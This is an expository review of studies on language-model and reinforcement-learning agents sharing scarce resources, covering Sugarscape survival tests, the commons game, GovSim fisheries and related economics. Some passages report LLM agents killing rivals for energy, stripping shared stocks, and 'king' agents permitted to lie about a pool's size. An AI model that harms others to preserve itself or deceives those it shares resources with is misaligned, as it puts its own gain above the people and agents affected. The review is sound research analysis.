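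Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested large language model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it dies when its energy runs out. Agents can give energy to each other, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

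In the most extreme test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the map. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83.3%. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% when it was told that it was a player in a simulation game.

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but their figures point to six per model and wording. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the averages fit as well. For example, GPT-4.1 mini's average of 2.83 acts of sharing, with a standard deviation of 6.94, is what six trials would give if one had 17 acts and the rest had none. On that basis, the results were:

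| Model | Trials with attacks | Trials with sharing | Trials with attacks, "game" wording | Trials with sharing, "game" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 0 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
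| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

The samples are too small to estimate rates precisely, and even GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one is not conclusive. Fisher's exact test gives about an 8% chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the added sentence had no effect.

The test also did not include a comparison run with plenty of food, so it can't show how much of the aggression was due to scarcity. In separate, longer runs with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often but attacked occasionally.

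The benefit of attacking was also unclear. With no food on the map, another 20 units of energy would postpone the attacker's death by at most 20 steps. However, the standard instructions said the grid contained energy sources, so a model could reasonably have expected to find some if it lived longer. In many trials, the two agents searched together until both ran out of energy.

The effect of the "game" sentence is weak evidence for Masumori and Ikegami's interpretation that GPT-4o's aggression came from a genuine survival instinct rather than from strategic play. The sentence didn't change the energy, the food or the result of an attack, so a simpler explanation is that GPT-4o responded to the wording. Five of the eight models never attacked under either wording, although all eight had the same resource rule.

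Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how scarce food was. Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could gather food, trade, move or attack on a nine-by-nine grid. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food, called upkeep, every turn and died if it ran out. Eight food sites produced a total of 24 units per turn, but the agents needed 32 at the lowest upkeep and 112 at the highest, so food was scarce from the start in every run.

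| Upkeep per agent | Completed trades | Attacks | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure, as human performance does under moderate stress. But the peak of 29 trades comes from a single run, and the trade totals partly reflect how long the agents lived. At an upkeep of 7, they took 201 actions before the game ended, compared with 648 at an upkeep of 2.

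Attacks fell only from about 12 or 13% of all actions at the lowest upkeep to 9% at the highest, while completed trades rose from just under 2% to 4%. There is no sign in these runs that a worse shortage made the agents more aggressive, but there were too few runs to rule it out.

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When a rival is worth more alive

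An agent has less reason to attack if it benefits from the other agent's survival. Pasichnyk also ran a version in which agents could reproduce, but only with a partner of the other type. That run had no attacks, compared with 76 and 85 in the two survival runs with the same upkeep. Potential partners may have been too valuable to harm. However, the cause is uncertain because this was a single run with a smaller map, fewer turns and a new option to send messages.

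Another version of Gathering gives agents a common interest in a different way. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a program that would control all ten agents and maximise the average reward per agent. The map had about 120 apple sites. Apples returned after 25 steps, and two beam hits removed an agent for 25 steps. After each test, the model received the results and could revise the program.

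An attack in this version only moves apples from one copy of the program to another and wastes time both could spend collecting. In one setting, the model saw only the average reward after each test. It wrote a program that gave each agent a strip of the map but also included rules for firing at nearby agents and chasing those already hit once.

In the other setting, the model was also given measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. It wrote a program that assigned each part of the map to the nearest agent and never fired. Gallego took these programs from representative runs, so they don't show how often each type appeared. Still, the combat rules show that a model may write rules for fighting even when fighting can't help it reach its goal.

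The extra measures barely changed how many apples the agents collected. Gemini's programs averaged 4.58 apples per step with the reward alone and 4.59 with the extra measures, and Claude's averaged 3.47 and 3.53. A simple program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired averaged only 1.29, so besides avoiding attacks, the agents needed a good way to divide the map.

Agents can also need one another because they need goods in different amounts. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Sugarscape with sugar and spice, in which an agent starves if it runs out of either. Half the agents use 3 or 4 units of sugar per turn but only 1 or 2 of spice, and the other half use more spice than sugar. Every agent starts with 45 to 85 units of each.

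Agents that use two goods at different rates can last longer by trading. Suppose two agents each start with 65 units of sugar and 65 of spice and gather nothing more. The first uses 3.5 sugar and 1.5 spice per turn, and the second uses the reverse. Without trade, each runs out of the good it needs most after about 19 turns. If the first gives the second 26 spice for 26 sugar, both can last 26 turns.

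Agents can still have a reason to attack despite this gain from trade. If one agent could seize everything the other had, it would last about 37 turns, longer than it would by trading. The other agent is worth more alive only if the food it will gather and trade in future is worth more than what it is carrying now. The agents in this Sugarscape can't rob one another outright, but they can agree to a trade and then fail to deliver, which makes each trade a small Prisoner's Dilemma.

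Hsing and colleagues ran 100 agents on the language model Qwen3-14B and instructed them to be self-interested. Many failed to cooperate even though their survival depended on it. Only 21.6% of their encounters led to a completed trade. Of the agents that died of hunger or old age, just 13% lived to old age and the rest starved.

The researchers then repeated the run with the same instructions but a version of the model they had trained on examples of cooperative reasoning. The examples came from a team version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and none involved Sugarscape. This time, 91.5% of encounters led to a trade and 85% of the agents reached old age. The resource rule was the same in both runs, so the difference came from the training.

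Agents also failed without self-interested instructions. In a population of unmodified agents with neutral instructions, 34.8% of encounters led to a trade and 75% of the agents starved. The trading success rate fell from 49.7% in the first 20 turns to 17.9% in turns 61 to 80.

Hsing and colleagues suggest that early failures made agents more pessimistic and less willing to trade. Agents with five or fewer successful trades became more self-interested, by an average of 1.32 points on a five-point scale, while those with more than 20 did not change. This fits their explanation, but becoming more self-interested may instead have led agents to complete fewer trades.

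Adding some of the specially trained agents, this time with cooperative instructions, did little to increase trade among the neutral agents until the added agents made up half the population. Even then, only 38.2% of encounters between neutral agents over the whole run led to a trade, although the rate reached 55.3% in turns 61 to 80.

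## Stocks that regrow only if some is left

How much a fish stock, forest or pasture grows back depends on how much of it is left, so agents can destroy it by taking too much, without ever attacking one another. In Gathering, by contrast, an apple returns after a fixed delay however many apples the agents have taken, so an agent has no reason to leave one behind.

### Who bears the cost of taking too much

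*Kant-Q* (2026), a paper on a learning method for shared resources, simulates a fishery in a lake that holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent. Each month the agents take their catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit.

Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. If each takes 10 tons, the 50 tons left double to 100, so together they can take 50 tons every month as long as they leave 50 tons in the lake.

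Suppose one agent takes 15 tons instead of 10. Only 45 tons remain, which double to 90, so the group must catch 10 tons less the next month for the stock to recover fully. If the agents share this cut equally, the agent that took more gains 5 tons and loses 2, while the others lose the remaining 8. An agent alone on a lake would gain 5 tons and lose all 10.

If all five agents take 15 tons each, the lake falls to 25 tons and recovers only to 50. When they try to take 15 tons each again, they empty it. Each agent ends up with 25 tons, whereas taking 10 tons a month would have given each of them 120 tons over a year.

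The method in *Kant-Q* avoids this by learning one action for all the agents, so its estimate of the value of an extra ton includes the whole loss. Every agent caught the full 120 tons. But this works only if all the agents follow the same rule, because an agent that chose its own catch would still have an incentive to take more.

### The tragedy of the commons

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made this problem famous with the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from selling it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, which all the herders share. The herders therefore keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture.

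Suppose an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does total damage D, shared equally among n herders. The owner gains if D/n is less than 1, but the group loses if D is greater than 1. With ten herders, the owner's interest conflicts with the group's when D is between 1 and 10.

Economists had already studied the problem in fisheries. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) linked overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning income beyond the cost of fishing. Suppose that with E boats on the water, each catches fish worth 10 − E per day and costs 2 per day to run. With four boats, each makes a profit of 4, for a total of 16. A fifth boat would make a profit of 3, so it joins, even though it reduces the profit of each of the other four by 1. Boats keep joining until there are eight and none makes a profit. The eight boats together catch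 fish worth 16 per day, compared with 24 when there were four.

Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, argues that Hardin misunderstood the cause of the tragedy of the commons. Hardin blamed individual freedom and growing demand in a limited world, while Gordon blamed open access. Karpoff points out that even two fishers racing each other can waste much of a fishery's value without exhausting the fish. Separating lost value from depletion is useful for simulated worlds, where agents may keep a stock alive and still get far less from it than they could. Hardin did recognise private property as a remedy, along with "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes.

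The prediction of ruin depends on several premises:

- Anyone can use the resource, and no user can keep others away.
- Each user keeps what it takes, while all users share the damage.
- Each user seeks its own gain, mainly in the short term.
- Users act independently and do not talk or make agreements.
- Users do not try to change the rules.

Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, accepts that the theory generally predicts well when users can't communicate effectively. She objects that many communities can communicate, and that they make rules about who may take how much, watch one another and punish violations. She cites an analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, which found that systems governed by farmers were in better condition, delivered more water and produced more crops than those run by the government, even after controlling for environmental differences.

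Making and enforcing rules is itself a social dilemma, because users benefit from good rules whether or not they helped to create or enforce them. Ostrom argues that a user will support new rules only if the expected benefit outweighs the combined burden of negotiating them, changing habits and monitoring others. Users of a plentiful resource have little to gain from this effort, so they tend to organise only after they notice substantial scarcity, when it may be too late to save the resource.

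Independent learners meet most of the assumptions behind the prediction that users will ruin a shared stock. They can't negotiate, so they are a good test of what happens without the institutions Ostrom describes.

### The commons game

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced such a test, which later researchers call Commons Harvest. As in Gathering, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that earns no reward in itself. Here a single hit removes another agent from the game for 25 steps.

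Whether a picked apple returns depends on how many apples remain within two squares of its place:

| Apples nearby | Chance of return per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never returns |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The average number of steps an apple takes to regrow is 1 divided by its chance of regrowing per step, as long as the number of nearby apples stays the same. If the agents take every apple in an area, nothing grows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

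To see how much an agent should leave, imagine a simplified patch with ten places for apples, all close enough to count as neighbours. The flow is the number of empty places multiplied by the chance that each one refills:

| Apples left | Empty places | Chance that each refills per step | Apples returning per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
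| 3 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Apples regrow fastest when the agents leave five, at an average of one every two steps. If they leave only two, the next apple takes more than 12 steps to appear.

An agent playing alone on a small map learned to harvest apples efficiently and sustainably. So if the apple stock collapses when a group plays, it is probably not because the agents can't learn how apples grow.

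### Four measures of a group's behaviour

A single agent's reward doesn't reliably indicate how well the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures. For N agents playing for T steps, let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i.

**Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step:

U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T

**Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

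E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The equality measure equals 1 when all agents earn the same. If two agents collect 60 and 20 apples, it is 0.75. If one of twelve agents collects everything, it is 1/12.

**Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If they pick apples at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode, it is about 500. If they pick everything at a steady rate in the first 200 steps and then find nothing, it is about 100.

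**Peace** is the average number of agents not in a time-out. If each of twelve agents is hit ten times in a 1,000-step episode and misses 250 steps as a result, peace is 9.

A group can score well on peace while destroying its food supply, because the peace score counts only the time agents lose to the beam.

### Plenty, collapse and conflict

Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

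During the naivety phase, which lasted about 900 episodes, agents at first wandered at random and picked the apples they came across. They were too clumsy to deplete the stock, and total rewards were close to their highest level. The agents gradually learned to head for areas with more apples. They also learned not to fire, because they gained nothing from it.

Tragedy began when the agents learned to pick apples so fast that the stock could not recover. At the worst point, they exhausted it about halfway through each episode and collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

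The recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents learned that when apples were very scarce, they could hit a rival and take the apples it would have picked. They then gradually learned to fire when apples were less scarce too. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

The stock recovered because agents in time-outs could not pick apples. Hardin similarly wrote that a shared pasture might last for centuries because wars, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and animals low.

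Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam. These agents could not fight, but they frequently exhausted the apples before an episode ended, and their final sustainability was considerably lower. This suggests that practice alone did not teach the group restraint, and that much of it depended on the beam.

The stock lasted because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment. They did not spare apples for one another's benefit, so it would be misleading to call the recovery cooperation. The beam also had little in common with the punishments that Ostrom found in successful communities. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table based on her work, includes penalties that depend on the seriousness of an offence, whereas a hit in the commons game removes an agent for 25 steps whether it has been greedy or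 careful.

The effect of fighting also depends on how the resource regrows. If apples return after a fixed delay, removing a rival doesn't help them regrow. But if regrowth depends on how many apples are left, an attack may leave more for everyone later, even if the attacker only meant to remove a competitor.

### Territories and inequality

An agent that controls part of the stock has more reason to leave apples there, because it will get most of what grows back. Perolat and colleagues tested whether agents could learn this by giving the beam to only one of twelve agents.

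That agent learned to guard a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others but collected more apples, because it generally kept a healthy stock there. The eleven unarmed agents stripped most of the rest of the map.

The experiment supports the idea that holding back is worthwhile for an agent that can keep others out. It is weaker evidence that groups will divide a resource peacefully, because the guard had a weapon its rivals could not use.

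In another experiment, all twelve agents could fire, and the researchers changed the walls instead. One map had four regions with a single entrance each. A second map had the same apples but more entrances, and a third had no inner walls. Rewards were more unequal when regions were easier to guard. An agent that learned early to keep others out could collect a large share of the apples.

This early advantage eventually disappeared on the map where all the single-entrance regions had similar supplies of apples. On another map, where the apples in one region were closer together and so grew back faster, the agent that got ahead early stayed ahead. Walls can thus help an agent protect a stock but leave other agents with much less.

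### The Schelling diagram

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram for groups too large for a two-by-two payoff matrix. The diagram describes a choice between two options when a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and how many others choose each.

Here, an agent can follow either a policy that uses the beam or one that doesn't. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other agents do not fire. One curve shows the average reward for an agent that fires, and another for an agent that doesn't. To choose a policy, an agent compares these two curves at the same point.

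After 3,000 training episodes, the curve for firing was higher at every point, so an agent did better by firing, no matter what the others did. The only Nash equilibrium was for all of them to fire, but the group's average reward was highest when seven agents did not fire.

The group does best with some firing, because it protects the apples, but the agents' incentives lead them to fire too much. If only one agent stopped firing, it would lose reward, even if its restraint helped the others.

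The incentives were different earlier in training. After 500 episodes, everyone's rewards fell when another agent stopped firing. By 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were not firing, each additional agent that stopped helped those that still fired and hurt those that didn't. This is probably because the agents that fired had fewer rivals able to drive them away, while the agents that didn't fire had to share the unguarded apples with more agents like themselves.

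Like an empirical payoff matrix, these results depend on which policies the researchers compared. For example, a policy that fired only at agents stripping a patch might produce different curves.

### Does valuing the future help?

Patience should help agents manage a stock, since restraint means giving up something now for more later. Ostrom lists a low discount rate, meaning that people give substantial weight to future benefits, among the conditions that help communities organise. But Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents attacked more in Gathering.

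Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when patience supports cooperation in a world that selfish behaviour can damage. In their simplest example, two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate by giving up a reward of c to benefit the other. The other agent gains b_A when the environment is productive and a smaller amount, b_B, when it is degraded. The environment is productive in the next step if both cooperate and degraded if either defects.

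Suppose both agents normally cooperate in either state. An agent that defects once saves c immediately, but in the next step it receives b_B instead of b_A. With discount factor γ, it does better to keep cooperating if

γ(b_A − b_B) > c, or γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

Geng and colleagues ran simulations with b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, so γ had to exceed one third. They set γ to 0.999, and initially defecting agents consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

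Two less forgiving agents could cooperate while the environment was productive and defect once it was degraded. A single defection would then end cooperation permanently, unless exploration restored it. This harsher punishment lowers the requirement to γ > c/b_A, or one fifth in the example. But exploring agents sometimes defect by accident, so the arrangement is fragile.

Under these conditions, agents have no reason to leave a cooperative arrangement, but they may not find it, because defecting all the time can also be stable. In the simulations, agents escaped mutual defection partly because they learned from small samples of experience, which made their estimates fluctuate.

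Group size matters too. In another version, k agents pay into a common fund, which multiplies their contributions by r_A in the productive state or r_B in the degraded one and divides the result equally. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of agents that defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Cooperation in both states can be stable only if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

With the simulation's values, r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2, the right-hand side can't exceed 4.4 because γ is below 1, so a group of five would fail this test however patient its members were. In a larger group, one defector is less likely to cause degradation, so each agent has less to gain from holding back.

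Patience has opposite effects in Gathering and in these games because the delayed rewards come from different behaviour:

| Environment | Choice | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Attack a rival | Less time to pick apples | More apples while the rival is gone |
| Geng and colleagues' two-agent game | Cooperate | Pay a cost | Receive larger benefits |
| Commons game | Leave apples | Collect fewer apples | More apples return |
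| Commons game | Attack a rival | Less time to pick apples | Less competition and less pressure on the stock |

In the commons game, both restraint and aggression can pay off later, so patience alone does not determine what an agent will learn there.

Suppose five apples remain in the ten-place patch and one agent has it to itself. If the agent picks apples only as fast as they regrow, it gets 0.5 apples per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this steady harvest is worth about 50 immediate apples, while picking the remaining five one after another is worth 4.9, so a patient agent leaves them. With a discount factor of 0.8, the steady harvest is worth only 2.5 and the five apples are worth 3.4, so an impatient agent takes them.

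If a rival is about to strip the patch, an agent that holds back gets nothing now or later, while one that joins in gets some of the apples. A text hosted by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, makes the same point about open fisheries, where others will take today whatever one fisher leaves for tomorrow.

Perolat and colleagues' agents had a default discount factor of 0.99 and still exhausted their apples. A patient agent has reason to leave some of the stock only if it can expect to benefit from it later, for instance because it controls a territory or because the other agents also hold back.

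### Taking turns with a common signal

Agents can also protect a stock by harvesting at different times. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) studied this in simulated fisheries with up to 64 independent learners. Each agent chose a fishing effort from 0 to 1. It could see its own previous effort and reward, but not the stock or the other agents.

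If the agents leave an amount x in the water, the next stock is

x · e^(r(1 − x/S))

where S is the level at which an unfished stock settles and r is the growth rate, which the researchers set to 1. If S is 100, leaving 50 fish produces a stock of about 82, and leaving 10 produces about 25. Fish are also easier to catch when there are more of them, so the same effort yields half as much from half the stock.

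Danassis and colleagues calculated what happens if every agent always fishes as hard as it can. The stock survives if S is above about 0.79 units per agent, but the agents exhaust it in one step if S is 0.5 or less. Just above 0.79, full effort still produces poor catches because it keeps the stock low, much as too many boats waste the value of Gordon's fishery.

The researchers then let the agents see a number that changed in a repeating cycle, like the days of the week. The number carried no information about the fish, and the rewards stayed the same. But the agents could learn to fish on some numbers and rest on others.

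In one example, four agents saw a signal that cycled through four numbers. Two learned to fish on the first and third numbers, and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. In another example, two agents with a cycle of three numbers took turns fishing on the first two and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

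Across the settings that Danassis and colleagues compared, the signal increased total rewards by an average of 258%. A few very large gains, including one of 3,306%, raise this average, partly because agents without the signal sometimes destroyed the stock early and earned very little. When fish were abundant, the signal raised rewards by less than 10%. It also widened the range of scarcity levels at which the stock lasted for a full 500-step episode, by 46% on average.

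Agents in this model can save the fish without taking turns, because the total catch depends on their combined effort. Two agents fishing at 80% put the same pressure on the stock as four at 40%. Taking turns seems to help by making a suitable level of effort easier to learn. When every agent fishes at every step, each one's results depend on small changes by all the others. A shared cycle lets agents coordinate those changes without communicating.

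A shared cycle can also spread the catch more evenly than territories do, and Danassis and colleagues report high levels of fairness. But an agent still keeps whatever it catches out of turn while the others share the damage, so the signal does not remove the incentive to overfish.

Whether the method works also depends on the learning algorithm. These results came from proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much a policy can change in each update. Another algorithm, DDPG, produced no sustainable policies in any setting, with or without the signal.

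## Language-model agents managing a shared stock

Unlike reinforcement learners, language-model agents can read before their first harvest how a stock regrows, and they can often discuss the harvest with one another. This helps, but groups still destroy stocks that could have supported them all.

### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test, GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that works like the one in *Kant-Q*. It holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. The agents decide privately how much to catch, and then they see what everyone took and can talk about it. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most twelve months.

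Two other scenarios have the same numbers. In one, shepherds graze sheep on a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a shared river.

Each model played each scenario five times. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main comparison never did. Several of them always emptied the pool in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units instead of the 120 it could have had over a year. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced these results.

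Newer models generally do better, but some still fail completely. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight of them on the fishery five times each. In 29 of the 40 runs, the lake lasted all twelve rounds with at least one agent still fishing. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, and its runs ended after 2.6 rounds on average. The comparison with the 2024 results is rough because the fishery was the easiest of the three original scenarios and Rehm added a rule that agents starve if they get too little.

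Mistral Large 3 failed in a different way. Its agents never overfished and the lake always survived, but most of the agents caught too little to live on, and on average only 1.6 of the five survived.

### One unit too many

A catch of 10 units each keeps the lake full. Suppose one agent takes 11 every round while the others stay at 10:

| Round | Stock at the start | Total taken | Left to double |
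|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| 2 | 98 | 51 | 47 |
| 3 | 94 | 51 | 43 |
| 4 | 86 | 51 | 35 |
| 5 | 70 | 51 | 19 |
| 6 | 38 | 38 | 0 |

The shortfall more than doubles each round, because the fish already missing would have doubled too. After n rounds, the stock is 100 − 2(2ⁿ − 1), while that is positive. If the agents divide the last 38 units in proportion to what they ask for, the over-taker finishes with about 63 units and the others with about 57 each. If the over-taker had taken only 10 each round, all five would have finished with 120.

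Even an agent that cares only about its own catch has no reason to take 11 from the start if the others will keep taking 10. Greed alone is therefore a poor explanation when a group empties the lake in the first few rounds. The agents may have failed to foresee this, or they may have expected the others to empty the lake anyway.

Taking more than 10 units a round does benefit an agent late in the game. An agent that starts taking 11 in round 7 gets about 63 units over the last six rounds instead of 60, because the lake runs out just as the game ends. In round 12, the last round, regrowth no longer matters, so if the others take 10 each, an agent can take the remaining 60 without losing anything.

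A known last round can also lead agents to take too much in earlier rounds. If all five agents try to empty the lake in round 12, each gets 20. An agent that expects this can take 60 in round 11, which is more than it would get by taking 10 and then 20. The others can reason the same way about round 10, so even agents with perfect foresight may not hold back if they don't trust one another.

An agent can also gain by taking too much if another agent takes less to make up for it. If one agent takes 11 units every round and another cuts its catch to 9, the stock stays at 100 and the first agent collects 132 units over the year. Piatti and colleagues tested whether a group would tolerate this by adding a newcomer to four GPT-4o agents after three months. They instructed the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the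 average catch per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In some runs, though, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Failures of foresight

Piatti and colleagues attribute most collapses to poor foresight. They gave each model separate test problems, including one set on how much to harvest without group discussion. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time across models. Stronger models may just be better at both tasks, but poor foresight is consistent with the fact that models that exhausted the stock immediately harmed themselves.

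An agent can also understand regrowth but fail to account for the other agents. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the first round of the pasture scenario and found that some agents each asked for half the pool. Half would be the right amount for a single shepherd, because the remaining grass doubles back to the limit, but if two of the five agents take half, nothing is left to regrow.

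Expecting the others to overgraze can be just as damaging. Some of the agents in the same study had to predict what the others would do before choosing their own harvest. Many predicted heavy grazing and tried to graze before the others did.

### Discussion and hints

Discussion can address both problems, because agents can agree on a limit and learn that the others intend to keep to it. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived more than 10% of the time, overuse rose by 22%. In most of the conversations they analysed, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount.

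However, GovSim's measure of overuse is crude. It counts an action as overuse only if a single agent takes more than the whole group could sustainably take, which is 50 units from a full lake. An agent that takes 11 units every round and ruins the lake would not be counted until the stock had fallen to 38 or less, and then only if it took more than half of what was left. Rehm therefore measured the group's total catch instead.

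Piatti and colleagues also helped agents sustain the resource by giving them a hint based on universalization, a concept from moral philosophy that means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They told each agent that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) adds that agents read this while choosing their harvest. With the hint, survival rose by an average of four months and the catch by 29 units.

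This is weaker evidence for moral reasoning than it looks, because the hint also includes the number the agents would otherwise have to calculate. And when all five agents run on the same model, asking "what if everyone did this?" may be a good way to predict the outcome as well as a moral exercise, because five copies given nearly the same prompt are likely to reach similar answers.

Yuan and colleagues made use of this similarity. Their agents all ran on Qwen3.5-35B and could not send messages, but each had a public label from A0 to A4. With the Theory of Scene method, an agent first works out whether the resource needs dividing and how, and then takes the share that belongs to its label. Nobody tells it how much to take. The researchers played 50 games per scenario. They report survival as a percentage, apparently the average share of the twelve rounds completed, which gives these averages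 in rounds:

| How the agents reasoned | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose from the current situation | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predicted the others, then responded | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Tested hypotheses about the others' strategies | 9.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Worked out a division of the resource | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

Agents can therefore protect a stock without talking, as long as they all divide it the same way. The study doesn't show that discussion is unnecessary in general, because it had no version with discussion and all five agents ran on the same model.

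In a 120-round version of the fishery, agents using the division method kept the lake full until close to the end and then emptied it. This was sensible because they knew when the game would stop and leftover fish were worth nothing. They were less reliable in the other scenarios. Half of the pollution runs had ended by round 28, typically after the agents divided up the whole pool instead of half of it in a single round, because an empty pool never recovers.

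### Assigned friends and enemies

The relationships a prompt describes between agents can matter even when those relationships don't affect the rewards. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents how they regarded one another, how much they trusted one another or how they responded to one another's proposals. They tested four models in groups of three agents, with five runs per condition, and combined survival, catch, equality and overuse into one score.

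In 10 of 12 comparisons, scores were clearly higher when every relation was positive than when every relation was negative. For GPT-4.1, the gap was more than 80 points out of 100. Whether positive relations also beat a prompt that mentioned no relations depended on the model. Stating that every relation was neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with the unmodified prompt, even though the statement added no information about the fish and gave no agent a reason to take more.

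### Bosses and kings

GovSim gives every agent the same rights, but Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, made them unequal in a game where four agents share a pool of 120 dollars. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to 120 dollars, but the pool collapses if less than 12 dollars remains. The agents cannot talk to one another.

In the equal version, all four choose at once, and each can take up to 30. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the other three took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king can lie to the others about the size of the pool.

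Each model played each version five times. The table gives the number of runs that lasted all twelve rounds for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie.

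The equal agents' success is less impressive than it looks, because they have little to gain from taking more. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. If it takes 3 dollars, it earns 1 dollar but gives up the 0.75 it would have earned by leaving them there, a net gain of 0.25. In GovSim, an agent keeps everything it catches and earns nothing from the fish left in the lake, so the temptation to take more is much stronger.

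Greed does not easily explain the kings' behaviour under the same payoffs. Suppose the other three leave 90 dollars in the pool. A king that takes it all earns 30, and the game ends. If it takes 30 instead, it earns 10 from its own share and 15 from the 60 left behind, and the pool refills to 120. Doing this for twelve rounds would earn it 300. A selfish king with any foresight would therefore leave enough for the pool to refill, but GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what was left, and their pools lasted one round on average.

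In separate questions, six of the models had to choose between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable strategy that yielded more in total. They chose correctly 92% to 96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also correctly answered every question about how much it could sustainably take. A model may therefore answer a direct question correctly and still not act on that answer during the game.

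Some kings did behave as selfish agents who plan ahead would. In the surviving runs that Borah examined in detail, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little in the early rounds and then a large share in the last round.

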